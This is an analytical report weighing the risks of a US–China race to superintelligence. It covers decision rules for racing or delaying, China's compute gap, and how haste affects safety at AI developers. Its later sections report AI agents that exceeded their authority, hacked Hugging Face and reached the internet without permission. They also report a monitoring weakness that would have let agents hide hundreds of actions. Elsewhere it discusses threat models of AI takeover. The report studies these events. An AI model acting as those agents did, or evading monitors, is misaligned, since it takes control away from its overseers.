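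The LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks whether a victory by the United States government (USG) would be any better than one by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The person asking is a citizen of neither country and wants to know how foreigners would live under each. One participant expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally because it keeps its capitalists under control. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industrial and military strength. That participant thinks the repression in Xinjiang bodes badly for a future entrusted to Xi, but also thinks poorly of America's present leaders.

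These are the impressions of forum users, and today's welfare policy may be a poor guide to what a government would do with almost unlimited wealth. But they ask the right question, because a Chinese victory is bad for someone only to the extent that it is worse than what would have happened otherwise. The difference may be enormous for an American official who expects to stay free, but it might be much smaller for a farmer in a country that neither side consults. If the American winners became tyrants, the difference could disappear for almost everyone.

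### Whether anyone could undo it

Compton could reasonably have hoped that Nazi rule would end some day. The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat" describes two weaknesses that have ended or softened such regimes. Leaders die, and their successors may not share their zeal, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Officials and citizens can also see freer and richer countries abroad and begin to doubt their own system. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. If the number of countries fell to one, he put the chance at 25%.

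Advanced AI could remove both weaknesses. An obedient system could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death, whatever his successors thought, and a state with a decisive advantage could ensure that no freer country remained for its citizens to compare with their own. But a dictatorship that tried to last forever would have to keep every later generation of its AI aligned, so it might eventually lose control.

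Loss of control is probably even harder to reverse than authoritarian dominance. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, observes that a smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds a place to suit itself, and that the original inhabitants can't undo the result. A foreign state with superintelligence would also be such a newcomer in a country it conquered. But human rulers quarrel, grow old and sometimes change their minds, and their subjects may still be there to take advantage of it. People who lose control of an AI can't count on similar opportunities, or on surviving to use them.

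Reversibility is another reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that elections every four years would let Americans change direction several times before anyone locked in the long-term future, while China might not change direction at all. This argument depends on elections still mattering once a few people control superintelligence.

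### The long run

Some people judge the outcomes mainly by the thousands or millions of years that might follow. Extinction would eliminate all the value of that future. A comfortable dictatorship might eliminate most of it, if the best futures depend on moral progress that only a free society makes. Slavery was abolished and women won the vote because people could argue against what nearly everyone around them believed. A government that made its present values permanent would also preserve any mistakes in them.

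Authoritarian dominance could therefore be nearly as bad as extinction even if the regime were not especially cruel. This argument for staying ahead differs from the fear of torture and prison camps, and it depends on a democracy making better use of the future. Suppose a magnificent future is possible and every other future is worth very little by comparison. If a democratic victory had a 10% chance of leading to it and a Chinese victory had a 5% chance, then compared with a democratic victory, a Chinese one would be half as bad as extinction, however magnificent the future was. If the chances were equal, it would not matter for the long run which of them won.

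### An AI in charge or a person

In what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) disputes that an AI seizing power would obviously be worse than a human doing so. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish. He adds that people often gain by behaving badly, whereas developers can choose training data that encourages good behaviour. He admits that future systems may be less nice, because a larger share of their training will be for economically useful work and a smaller share for being helpful, honest and harmless.

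An AI or a person who takes over, however, is not typical. If an AI has seized power, its developers' alignment techniques have probably failed, and it may have goals that people would find completely alien. Davidson acknowledges that a human who seizes power is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous.

A reply in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* explains why this could reverse the ranking. Nobody knows what advanced AI systems will value, so their values could vary much more than people's do. Suppose that on a scale of goodness humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30 (these numbers are invented). If only the worst tenth of each would seize power, the humans who did so would average about 32 and the AI systems about 7, even though AI systems are better on average overall.

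Another commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that researchers had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The commenter also complains that readers take "might be worse" to mean "will be worse". The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 weaken the case for assuming that AI systems will stay nice once they can act on their own.

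If Davidson is right that an AI takeover would be milder than most people fear, authoritarian dominance looks worse by comparison, and racing to prevent it, despite the risk of misalignment, looks more reasonable. But his distrust of powerful people applies to whoever controls the winning system, including Americans, so it also makes winning the race less attractive.

### Futures worse than extinction

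Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If life under a regime is so miserable that its subjects would be better off dead, and nobody can escape or overthrow it, each further generation adds to the harm, whereas extinction happens only once.

Even under the worst regimes of the twentieth century, most people kept trying to stay alive, and many had children and friends they loved. This is strong evidence that they found their lives worth living. But some hoped for better times, and a permanent tyranny would take that hope away.

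A ruler with obedient machines does not need to terrorise anyone, since he no longer depends on people who might disobey. A locked-in regime would be worse than extinction only if its ruler wanted his subjects to suffer or did not care that they did, and a ruler who did care could provide for them cheaply. Futures worse than extinction are therefore a small share of the possible dictatorships, but they may still matter if they are bad enough. Misaligned AI might also cause suffering on a large scale, so an argument that includes the worst dictatorships has to include the worst outcomes of misalignment too.

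If Chinese dominance would be worse than extinction, and China were about to finish a superintelligence, the best remaining hope would be for China to lose control of it and for everyone to die. Few people who repeat "better dead than Red" would accept this. Most of them probably mean that dominance is terrible and worth a large risk of extinction to prevent, which can be true even if extinction is worse.

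### A rule for deciding

A government deciding whether to build superintelligence can use this comparison in a decision rule. The rule counts loss of control as a loss of 1. Let *p* be the government's own chance of losing control if it builds, *q* the chance that the rival builds if the government abstains, *r* the rival's chance of losing control if it builds, and *w* the badness of the rival's dominance as a fraction of the badness of loss of control.

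If the government builds, and is certain to come first, its expected loss is *p*. If it abstains, the rival builds with probability *q*. The rival then either loses control, at a cost of 1, or keeps control and dominates, at a cost of *w*. The government should build only if

*p* < *q* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *w*].

In Katzke and Futerman's example of an American government that chooses to race, *p* is 0.10, *q* is 0.20 and *w* is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.20 for any value of *r*. This is greater than *p*, so the government builds.

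Katzke and Futerman set *w* at 1 because a state that puts survival first regards being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. The political scientist Nathan Sears objected that no nation can survive the end of humanity, so a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation. Katzke and Futerman agree, but reply that a state may still consider the threat from its rival more likely. They add that human survival matters more than American security from humanity's point of view, though they call Compton's position extreme.

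A country's citizens may not share its government's priorities. Suppose China would have a 10% chance of losing control (*r* = 0.10). The government should then not build if *w*, which measures how bad Chinese dominance would be relative to extinction, is below about 0.44. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be 40% as bad as extinction should therefore oppose building, even though the same odds would persuade a government that considers the two equally bad (*w* = 1).

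The table gives the highest risk of losing control that a government should accept at different values of *w*, with *r* still at 0.10.

| Badness of the rival's dominance (*w*) | If the rival builds with 20% probability | If the rival builds with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than one's own victory) | 2% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 27.5% |
| 1 (as bad as loss of control) | 20% | 50% |
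| 2 (worse than extinction) | 38% | 95% |

Compton's supposed limit would imply a very low *w*. If there was a 20% chance of a German bomb, and that bomb was as likely as an American one to ignite the air, then abandoning the American bomb over a three-in-a-million risk of ignition makes sense only for someone who considers Nazi rule about one eighty-thousandth as bad as extinction. Hardly anyone would say that, which is another reason to doubt that he ever made such a calculation.

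Nobody knows what a rival would do with its victory, so *w* has to be an average over many possible regimes, and a few terrible ones can account for most of it. If 95% of them would be 0.3 times as bad as loss of control and 5% would be ten times as bad, the average is about 0.79. This is above the 0.44 threshold in Katzke and Futerman's example, so building would be the better choice even though 95% of the possible regimes fall below the threshold.

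### Delaying instead of giving up

A government that delays instead faces the same trade-off as before, between a safer system and a rival with more time. If *s* is the chance that the rival comes first, the expected loss is

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *w*].

Suppose that a delay cuts *p* from 0.10 to 0.06 but raises *s* from 0.05 to 0.10, and that *r* is 0.10.

| | Expected loss if *w* = 1 | Expected loss if *w* = 0.3 |
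|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0.145 | 0.114 |
| Delay | 0.154 | 0.091 |

Pressing on is slightly better than delaying when *w* is 1, and the two are equally good when *w* is 0.8. When *w* is 0.3, the delay reduces the expected loss by about a fifth. Someone who puts *w* at 0.6 should therefore accept this delay, but on the figures in the first example they should still build rather than give up. Moderate hawks and moderate safety advocates could agree on that policy without settling which outcome they fear more.

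The result depends heavily on how much the delay raises the rival's chance of coming first. If that chance rose to 20% instead of 10%, the delay would be worthwhile only if *w* were below about 0.24.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) tried to do better with a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws each uncertain quantity many times from a range of plausible values and averages the results. The quantities include how long each country would take, the risk of extinction with either in the lead, and the value of the future depending on which builds an aligned system first. Extinction counts as 0, and a system built by an international consortium without time pressure counts as 1.

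To niplav's surprise, racing came out ahead of not racing. But advocating an international project was better than racing if the advocacy had at least a 20% chance of success. The calculation depends on ranges that one person chose, so it is weak evidence that a race would be good. The result about advocacy is more useful, because it suggests that even someone whose assumptions favour racing can have good reason to try diplomacy first, unless it is very unlikely to succeed.

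### What the rule leaves out

Several things that could change the answer do not appear in either formula:

- Racing could start a war, and a victorious democracy could become a tyranny. Both would make building worse than *p* alone suggests.
- The formulas give a world without superintelligence the same value as a safe victory. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty will count a long wait as a loss.
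- The rival might come first without dominating anyone. As one participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out, the real choice may be between China reaching AGI six to twelve months after the United States and three to six months after.
- The choice may come up again with each new generation of AI. A 10% risk taken three times adds up to about 27%.
- The people who estimate the risks often have an interest in the answer. A government that wants to build can usually find somebody who thinks *p* is low.
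- An average treats a certain small loss and a small chance of extinction as interchangeable. Some people would refuse any avoidable chance of extinction, whatever the average came to.

The rule's most serious omission is that it treats *q* as a fact about China, when an American decision to build may cause China to build faster or with less care. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the related point that a race can leave the United States stronger relative to China but worse off than if it had never started one. An American lead at the end would therefore not show that racing had been right.

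China's leaders also have to compare dominance with catastrophe, but the dominance they fear is American. Even Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that a runaway nuclear explosion might leave him ruling a planet turned into a glowing star, according to his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Nautilus notes that this was not why Germany neglected the bomb.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. If both fear the rival more than catastrophe, both race. Between these cases, they may face a trust dilemma.

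In another, lopsided case, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Persuading Americans to adopt Compton's ranking would then do little good unless the Chinese leadership came to share it. In the model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, the less the winner stands to gain over the loser, the less fear of catastrophe it takes to make pausing each side's best choice. A believable American promise not to dominate China could therefore lower *q* and make the Chinese leadership easier to persuade.

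## How close China is and whether it is racing

The chance that a delay lets China build superintelligence first depends on how far behind China is and whether it is even trying to. China is far behind in computing power, but its models are apparently only months behind in quality, and it may not be behind at all in using AI across its economy.

### Computing power

The widest gap is in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon make. It uses total processing performance, which counts the calculations a chip can do but not how well thousands of chips work together, and it assumes that both companies keep to their plans. The gap exists mainly because Chinese factories lack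 extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

A country's chip production differs from the computing power its developers can use, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese developers get many of their chips from abroad. Anthropic cites another study, which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. That advantage is big but much smaller than 25 to 1, and it assumes rules that did not exist when Anthropic published the figure in May 2026.

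Chinese companies have several ways around American export controls on chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Rendall and colleagues point out that the American government has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

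### Model performance

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to measure, and Anthropic's estimate of at least several months is deliberately vague. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese models as sometimes a bit closer to American ones and sometimes a bit further away.

A lag of a few months is shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. If leading developers quadruple the computing power they use every year, a country with an eleventh as much as the United States would need about 21 months to reach today's American level. Part of the discrepancy arises because several American companies split the national total and use much of it to serve customers, so the best laboratories in the two countries may be closer than the totals imply. Chinese researchers are also very good and have had to learn to use computing power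 more efficiently.

Chinese developers also copy better models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This saves much of the work of finding out how to produce those answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk, and of using those models as research tools. Anthropic competes with these companies, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint. Anthropic also quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

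How much of China's progress comes from copying matters more for the race than how many months it is behind. A lag of several months is consistent with either copying or independent research. A developer can distil only a model that already exists, so if Chinese companies stay close mainly by copying, they could remain a near second for years and still have trouble coming first. If they stay close through their own research, they could overtake an American industry that stopped.

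Outsiders have misjudged the gap before. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and there is some evidence that Western observers tend to overestimate Chinese progress. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, because some models are not released publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that it helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst said that his side was still sharpening its swords while the other had mounted a Gatling gun. That is only one analyst's impression, but a country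 can be months behind in general and much further behind in a particular dangerous skill.

### Use across the economy

China has its best chance of leading in deployment, where nobody has expressed the gap in months. Beijing's AI+ Initiative is a plan to spread AI through industry and government. Chinese developers have also released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Lowy Institute article notes that these models have customers abroad, including some American technology companies. Anthropic replies that businesses still use them less than the best closed models, and that Chinese developers are starting to keep their own best models closed.

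It nevertheless warns that a country with slightly worse models could gain more from AI by adopting it faster. Some American officials now define victory similarly. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". If the contest is over adoption, a few extra months of lead at the frontier make little difference, and neither side has much reason to take risks with superintelligence. Deployment matters for authoritarian dominance only if a country can dominate others through wide use of ordinary AI.

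### The case that the race is mostly American-made

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) discussed the risks of talk of an AI race years before ChatGPT. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, has since written a much stronger paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length.

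Ó hÉigeartaigh starts from the point that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In the strong version of the race narrative, China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to gain lasting dominance. He finds that almost everyone who promotes this version is in the West, and that it does not match how people in China describe their own work. Many of its promoters also stand to gain investment, looser rules or influence. He concludes that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

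In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with "When the chips are down", a paper on how technology companies have used the story. One co-author summarised the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration a list of policy requests that mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its argument for looser copyright rules on training data. Opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

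These episodes are good evidence about American lobbying. They are weaker evidence about China, since a company can profit from a true warning. The article's evidence about what China itself is doing deserves more weight:

- The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.
- The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
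- China's main planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".
- The government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power together, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would require.

The last point is the strongest because it concerns conduct, which a government would find harder to disguise than the wording of a plan. The silence about AGI is weaker evidence. By the same standard, Washington is hardly racing either. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. American companies are pursuing superintelligence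 anyway, and a Chinese company could do so without orders from Beijing.

### The case that China is racing

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China had started to talk about superintelligence too. Transformer argues that Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba is a giant with its own revenue, so the comparison is weak evidence about the wider Chinese industry.

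The Chinese state also has ambitions in AI. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. American fears of losing a race began as a reaction to that document, so it is hard to call the idea of a race wholly American. Amadori and colleagues, who consider the race a real danger, cite more recent signs of government interest. Most of the evidence can be read in two ways.

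| What China has said or done | If it is racing to superintelligence | If it is competing in an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads say they want AGI | They mean it, and the state will back whoever gets close | They need to attract staff and investors, like their American counterparts |
| The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics | It is paying for the infrastructure of a race | Most of the money may go to factories and applications |
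| The authorities warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States | They are guarding secrets that could decide the contest | They fear that Washington will detain people for use in other disputes |
| The armed forces want to catch up with America through AI | Superintelligence is the natural end of that policy | They want better drones and cyberweapons |
| Companies smuggle chips and copy American models | They will do anything to stay in reach of the frontier | Any company wants the best tools and the cheapest route to a good product |

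None of the five clearly separates the two readings. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether it is a decisive race for AGI that would give the winner a permanent advantage.

Both sides often overlook the reason for China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. They do better by using the country's factories and industrial data. Others emphasize the beliefs of several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who think that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world and so doubt that ever-larger language models will achieve it.

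The two explanations have opposite implications for American policy. If a shortage of chips is keeping China from racing, selling it more could start the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh says does not exist. If Chinese leaders do not see superintelligence as a prize, American talk of a decisive contest is more likely than chip sales to change their minds. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the article's evidence does not distinguish between them.

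### Safety practice in the two countries

The argument that a less careful rival will build superintelligence anyway needs evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. The jailbreak tests and the small number of published safety evaluations described earlier are some evidence of this. Anthropic also reports that none of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers by 2025. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests in those areas far more often than leading American models.

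Open weights make this worse, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. The evidence on preventing misuse therefore favours the American companies fairly clearly, although much of it reaches the public through one of them.

For loss of control, however, no comparison yet shows which country's developers would be more likely to notice that a very capable system was misaligned, and to stop. A laboratory that publishes no evaluations may not run any, or it may keep the results private. The best-known cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action on the internet in 2026 involved American companies, but this is partly because their models are more capable and they are willing to disclose accidents, so it does not show that they are more careless. Still, a developer at the frontier meets new dangers first, so it needs a higher standard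 of care than one several months behind.

Rivals outside China could also be careless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably never had the computing power to matter, but a policy aimed only at China would not restrain any of them.

### What China says about loss of control

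*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) finds that Chinese scholars and policymakers clearly acknowledge long-term security risks from advanced AI. An influential minority of scholars go further. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared the technology to uranium and radium, which humanity might have been better off not discovering. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that a superintelligence may see people the way people see ants.

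The national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework in September 2024 that lists AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans among its future risks. American safety advocates describe similar risks. But Chinese officials also use "safety" to mean preventing AI from producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information. A government can therefore have strict rules about what chatbots say without ensuring that anyone could shut down a more advanced system.

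These statements are easy to make, and Anthropic notes that growing concern among Chinese researchers has not yet led to matching safety practices. But the statements are evidence against the assumption that Beijing cannot understand the danger. China's ruling party insists on controlling every other institution, so it has an obvious reason to dislike a machine it cannot control.

### How quickly the picture could change

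Evidence about China's aims in 2026 is a poor guide to its aims in 2028. A secret project large enough to win would be hard to hide, so a sudden decision to race is the more likely surprise. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI at some point, and it could then speed up quickly by pooling the country's computing power. If the largest Chinese developer had a fifth of the national total (an invented figure), giving it the rest would multiply its computing power by five. If computing power quadruples each year, as in the earlier example, that increase equals about 14 months of growth.

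American behaviour might prompt such a change of mind. The White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, during an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from Cambridge whose contributors also warn that talk of a race can help cause one. This is plausible, and an arms race has started that way before. So far, though, the evidence is mostly anecdotes and predictions. China set its goal for 2030 before Americans began to talk of a race, and nobody has shown that Beijing has sped up in response to such talk.

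Copying limits what the leader can gain by developing AI faster. AI knowledge is "leaky", according to an article in Lawfare, because others rapidly copy and distil it. Suppose Chinese developers always need six months to copy what an American company releases. If the Americans double their speed, China is still six months behind, although each of those months now contains twice as much progress. That helps if the goal is the greatest possible military superiority, but it provides no extra time for alignment. Better security would lengthen the lead in months, and so would keeping the best models away from the public, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query.

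Theft of the model itself would do more damage than distillation, because the thief gets everything at once, including systems the developer never released. It still would not make the two countries equal, because a stolen model needs chips to run on. A country with an eleventh of the computing power could run only about an eleventh as many copies. The Lowy Institute article predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and that the United States probably could not keep a monopoly any better than it did with the atomic bomb. That forecast is reasonable for the model itself, but once AI systems do most of the research, the country running more copies would start to increase its lead again, at the stage when its engineers had the least time to check what they had built.

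## How haste affects safety at AI developers

The case for slowing down depends on the claim that people who build AI in a hurry are more likely to build it misaligned. Supporting this claim would require evidence that competition makes developers less careful and that less careful development makes their systems more dangerous. American companies provided plenty of evidence on the first point in 2026, but it is much harder to observe how much extra care improves alignment.

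### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The promise applied whatever other companies did, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw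 no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's promises to delay "highly capable" models now depend on what its competitors are doing. These are models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

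| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
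| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out. It describes a close race, where the danger is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning. If that reasoning relied heavily on the danger from other companies' systems, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would have to approve it.

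Even the promise to delay when ahead may rarely apply, because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The version Anthropic published in July 2026 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's decision to drop its old pledge is strong evidence that competition affects what a developer will promise, but it does not show that any model became less safe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen yet, and its new policy also introduced regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The old pledge may have been weaker than it seemed, since the company gave it up before competition had tested it.

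### The pauses of 2026

Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down anyway, but only for weeks at a time.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July, and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training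 run in which a model used tools.

That gap in monitoring is some of the most direct evidence about haste. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, so leaving some runs unmonitored had saved money and computing power, as one would expect of a company in a race. But OpenAI doesn't say that competition was the reason, and it may simply have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

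OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Outside experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the hack took $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That is trivial for a company valued at over a trillion dollars, so most of the competitive harm must have come from lost time.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model reached the internet without permission. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

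Late that month OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later and just before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing intensely for business customers. That is a long time for such customers to wait, but nobody has published an estimate of what the delay cost OpenAI.

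Anthropic had paused some of its training environments in August, and Nolan linked this to unauthorised actions by AI agents. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

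Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research while training was delayed. Amodei says this makes up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still calls the delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The delay therefore weakens Anthropic's position against OpenAI far more than it weakens the United States' position against China.

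Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other factors could have caused the rise. The real cost will be clear only if customers leave for a competitor's newer model in 2027.

As a precaution, Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

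These cases show that a leading developer can pause for weeks without losing its position. They are poor evidence about longer delays, because no company has yet accepted a delay that would clearly put it behind its competitors.

### What the incidents show about alignment

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These agents were misaligned in the sense used in this report, and the incidents are good evidence that current training does not reliably stop capable agents from exceeding their authority.

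The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every such weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on, but the two groups have not verified this. Even if a developer sees no misbehaviour, its monitoring may therefore have missed some.

None of this shows that people would lose control of a superintelligence. An agent may exceed its authority because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, even if it has no lasting aim of gaining power. OpenAI contained the September incident, though that is little evidence that it could contain a far more capable system. Sceptics and safety advocates can both learn from the incidents how today's methods fail and still disagree about whether better methods will be enough for more capable systems.

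The incidents are even weaker evidence about haste. It is hard to tell whether more time would have prevented them, because there is no equally advanced developer in less of a hurry to compare with OpenAI. If incidents have become more common, the faster development that METR found at Anthropic may be part of the cause, but more capable models, wider use or closer monitoring may also have contributed.

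GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra are a better comparison, because OpenAI made both and spent almost two more months before releasing the second. Outside evaluators could run the same tests on both to measure whether the newer model exceeds its authority less often. The result would still combine the effect of the extra time with the effects of anything else OpenAI changed.

### Whether more time helps

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has estimated how much preparation affects the risk of AI takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, A to E, which assume progressively less will to deal with the problem. He estimates a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for reducing the risk. *AI 2040*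 also has a "Plan C", which, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes that the leading company is responsible and willing to slow down for several months.

Suppose a government could move from Plan E to Plan A, and that a rival developing advanced AI first would be as bad as losing control of AI. The simple rule for waiting would still favour the move unless waiting gave the rival more than a 73% chance of being first, and few hawks would put the chance that high.

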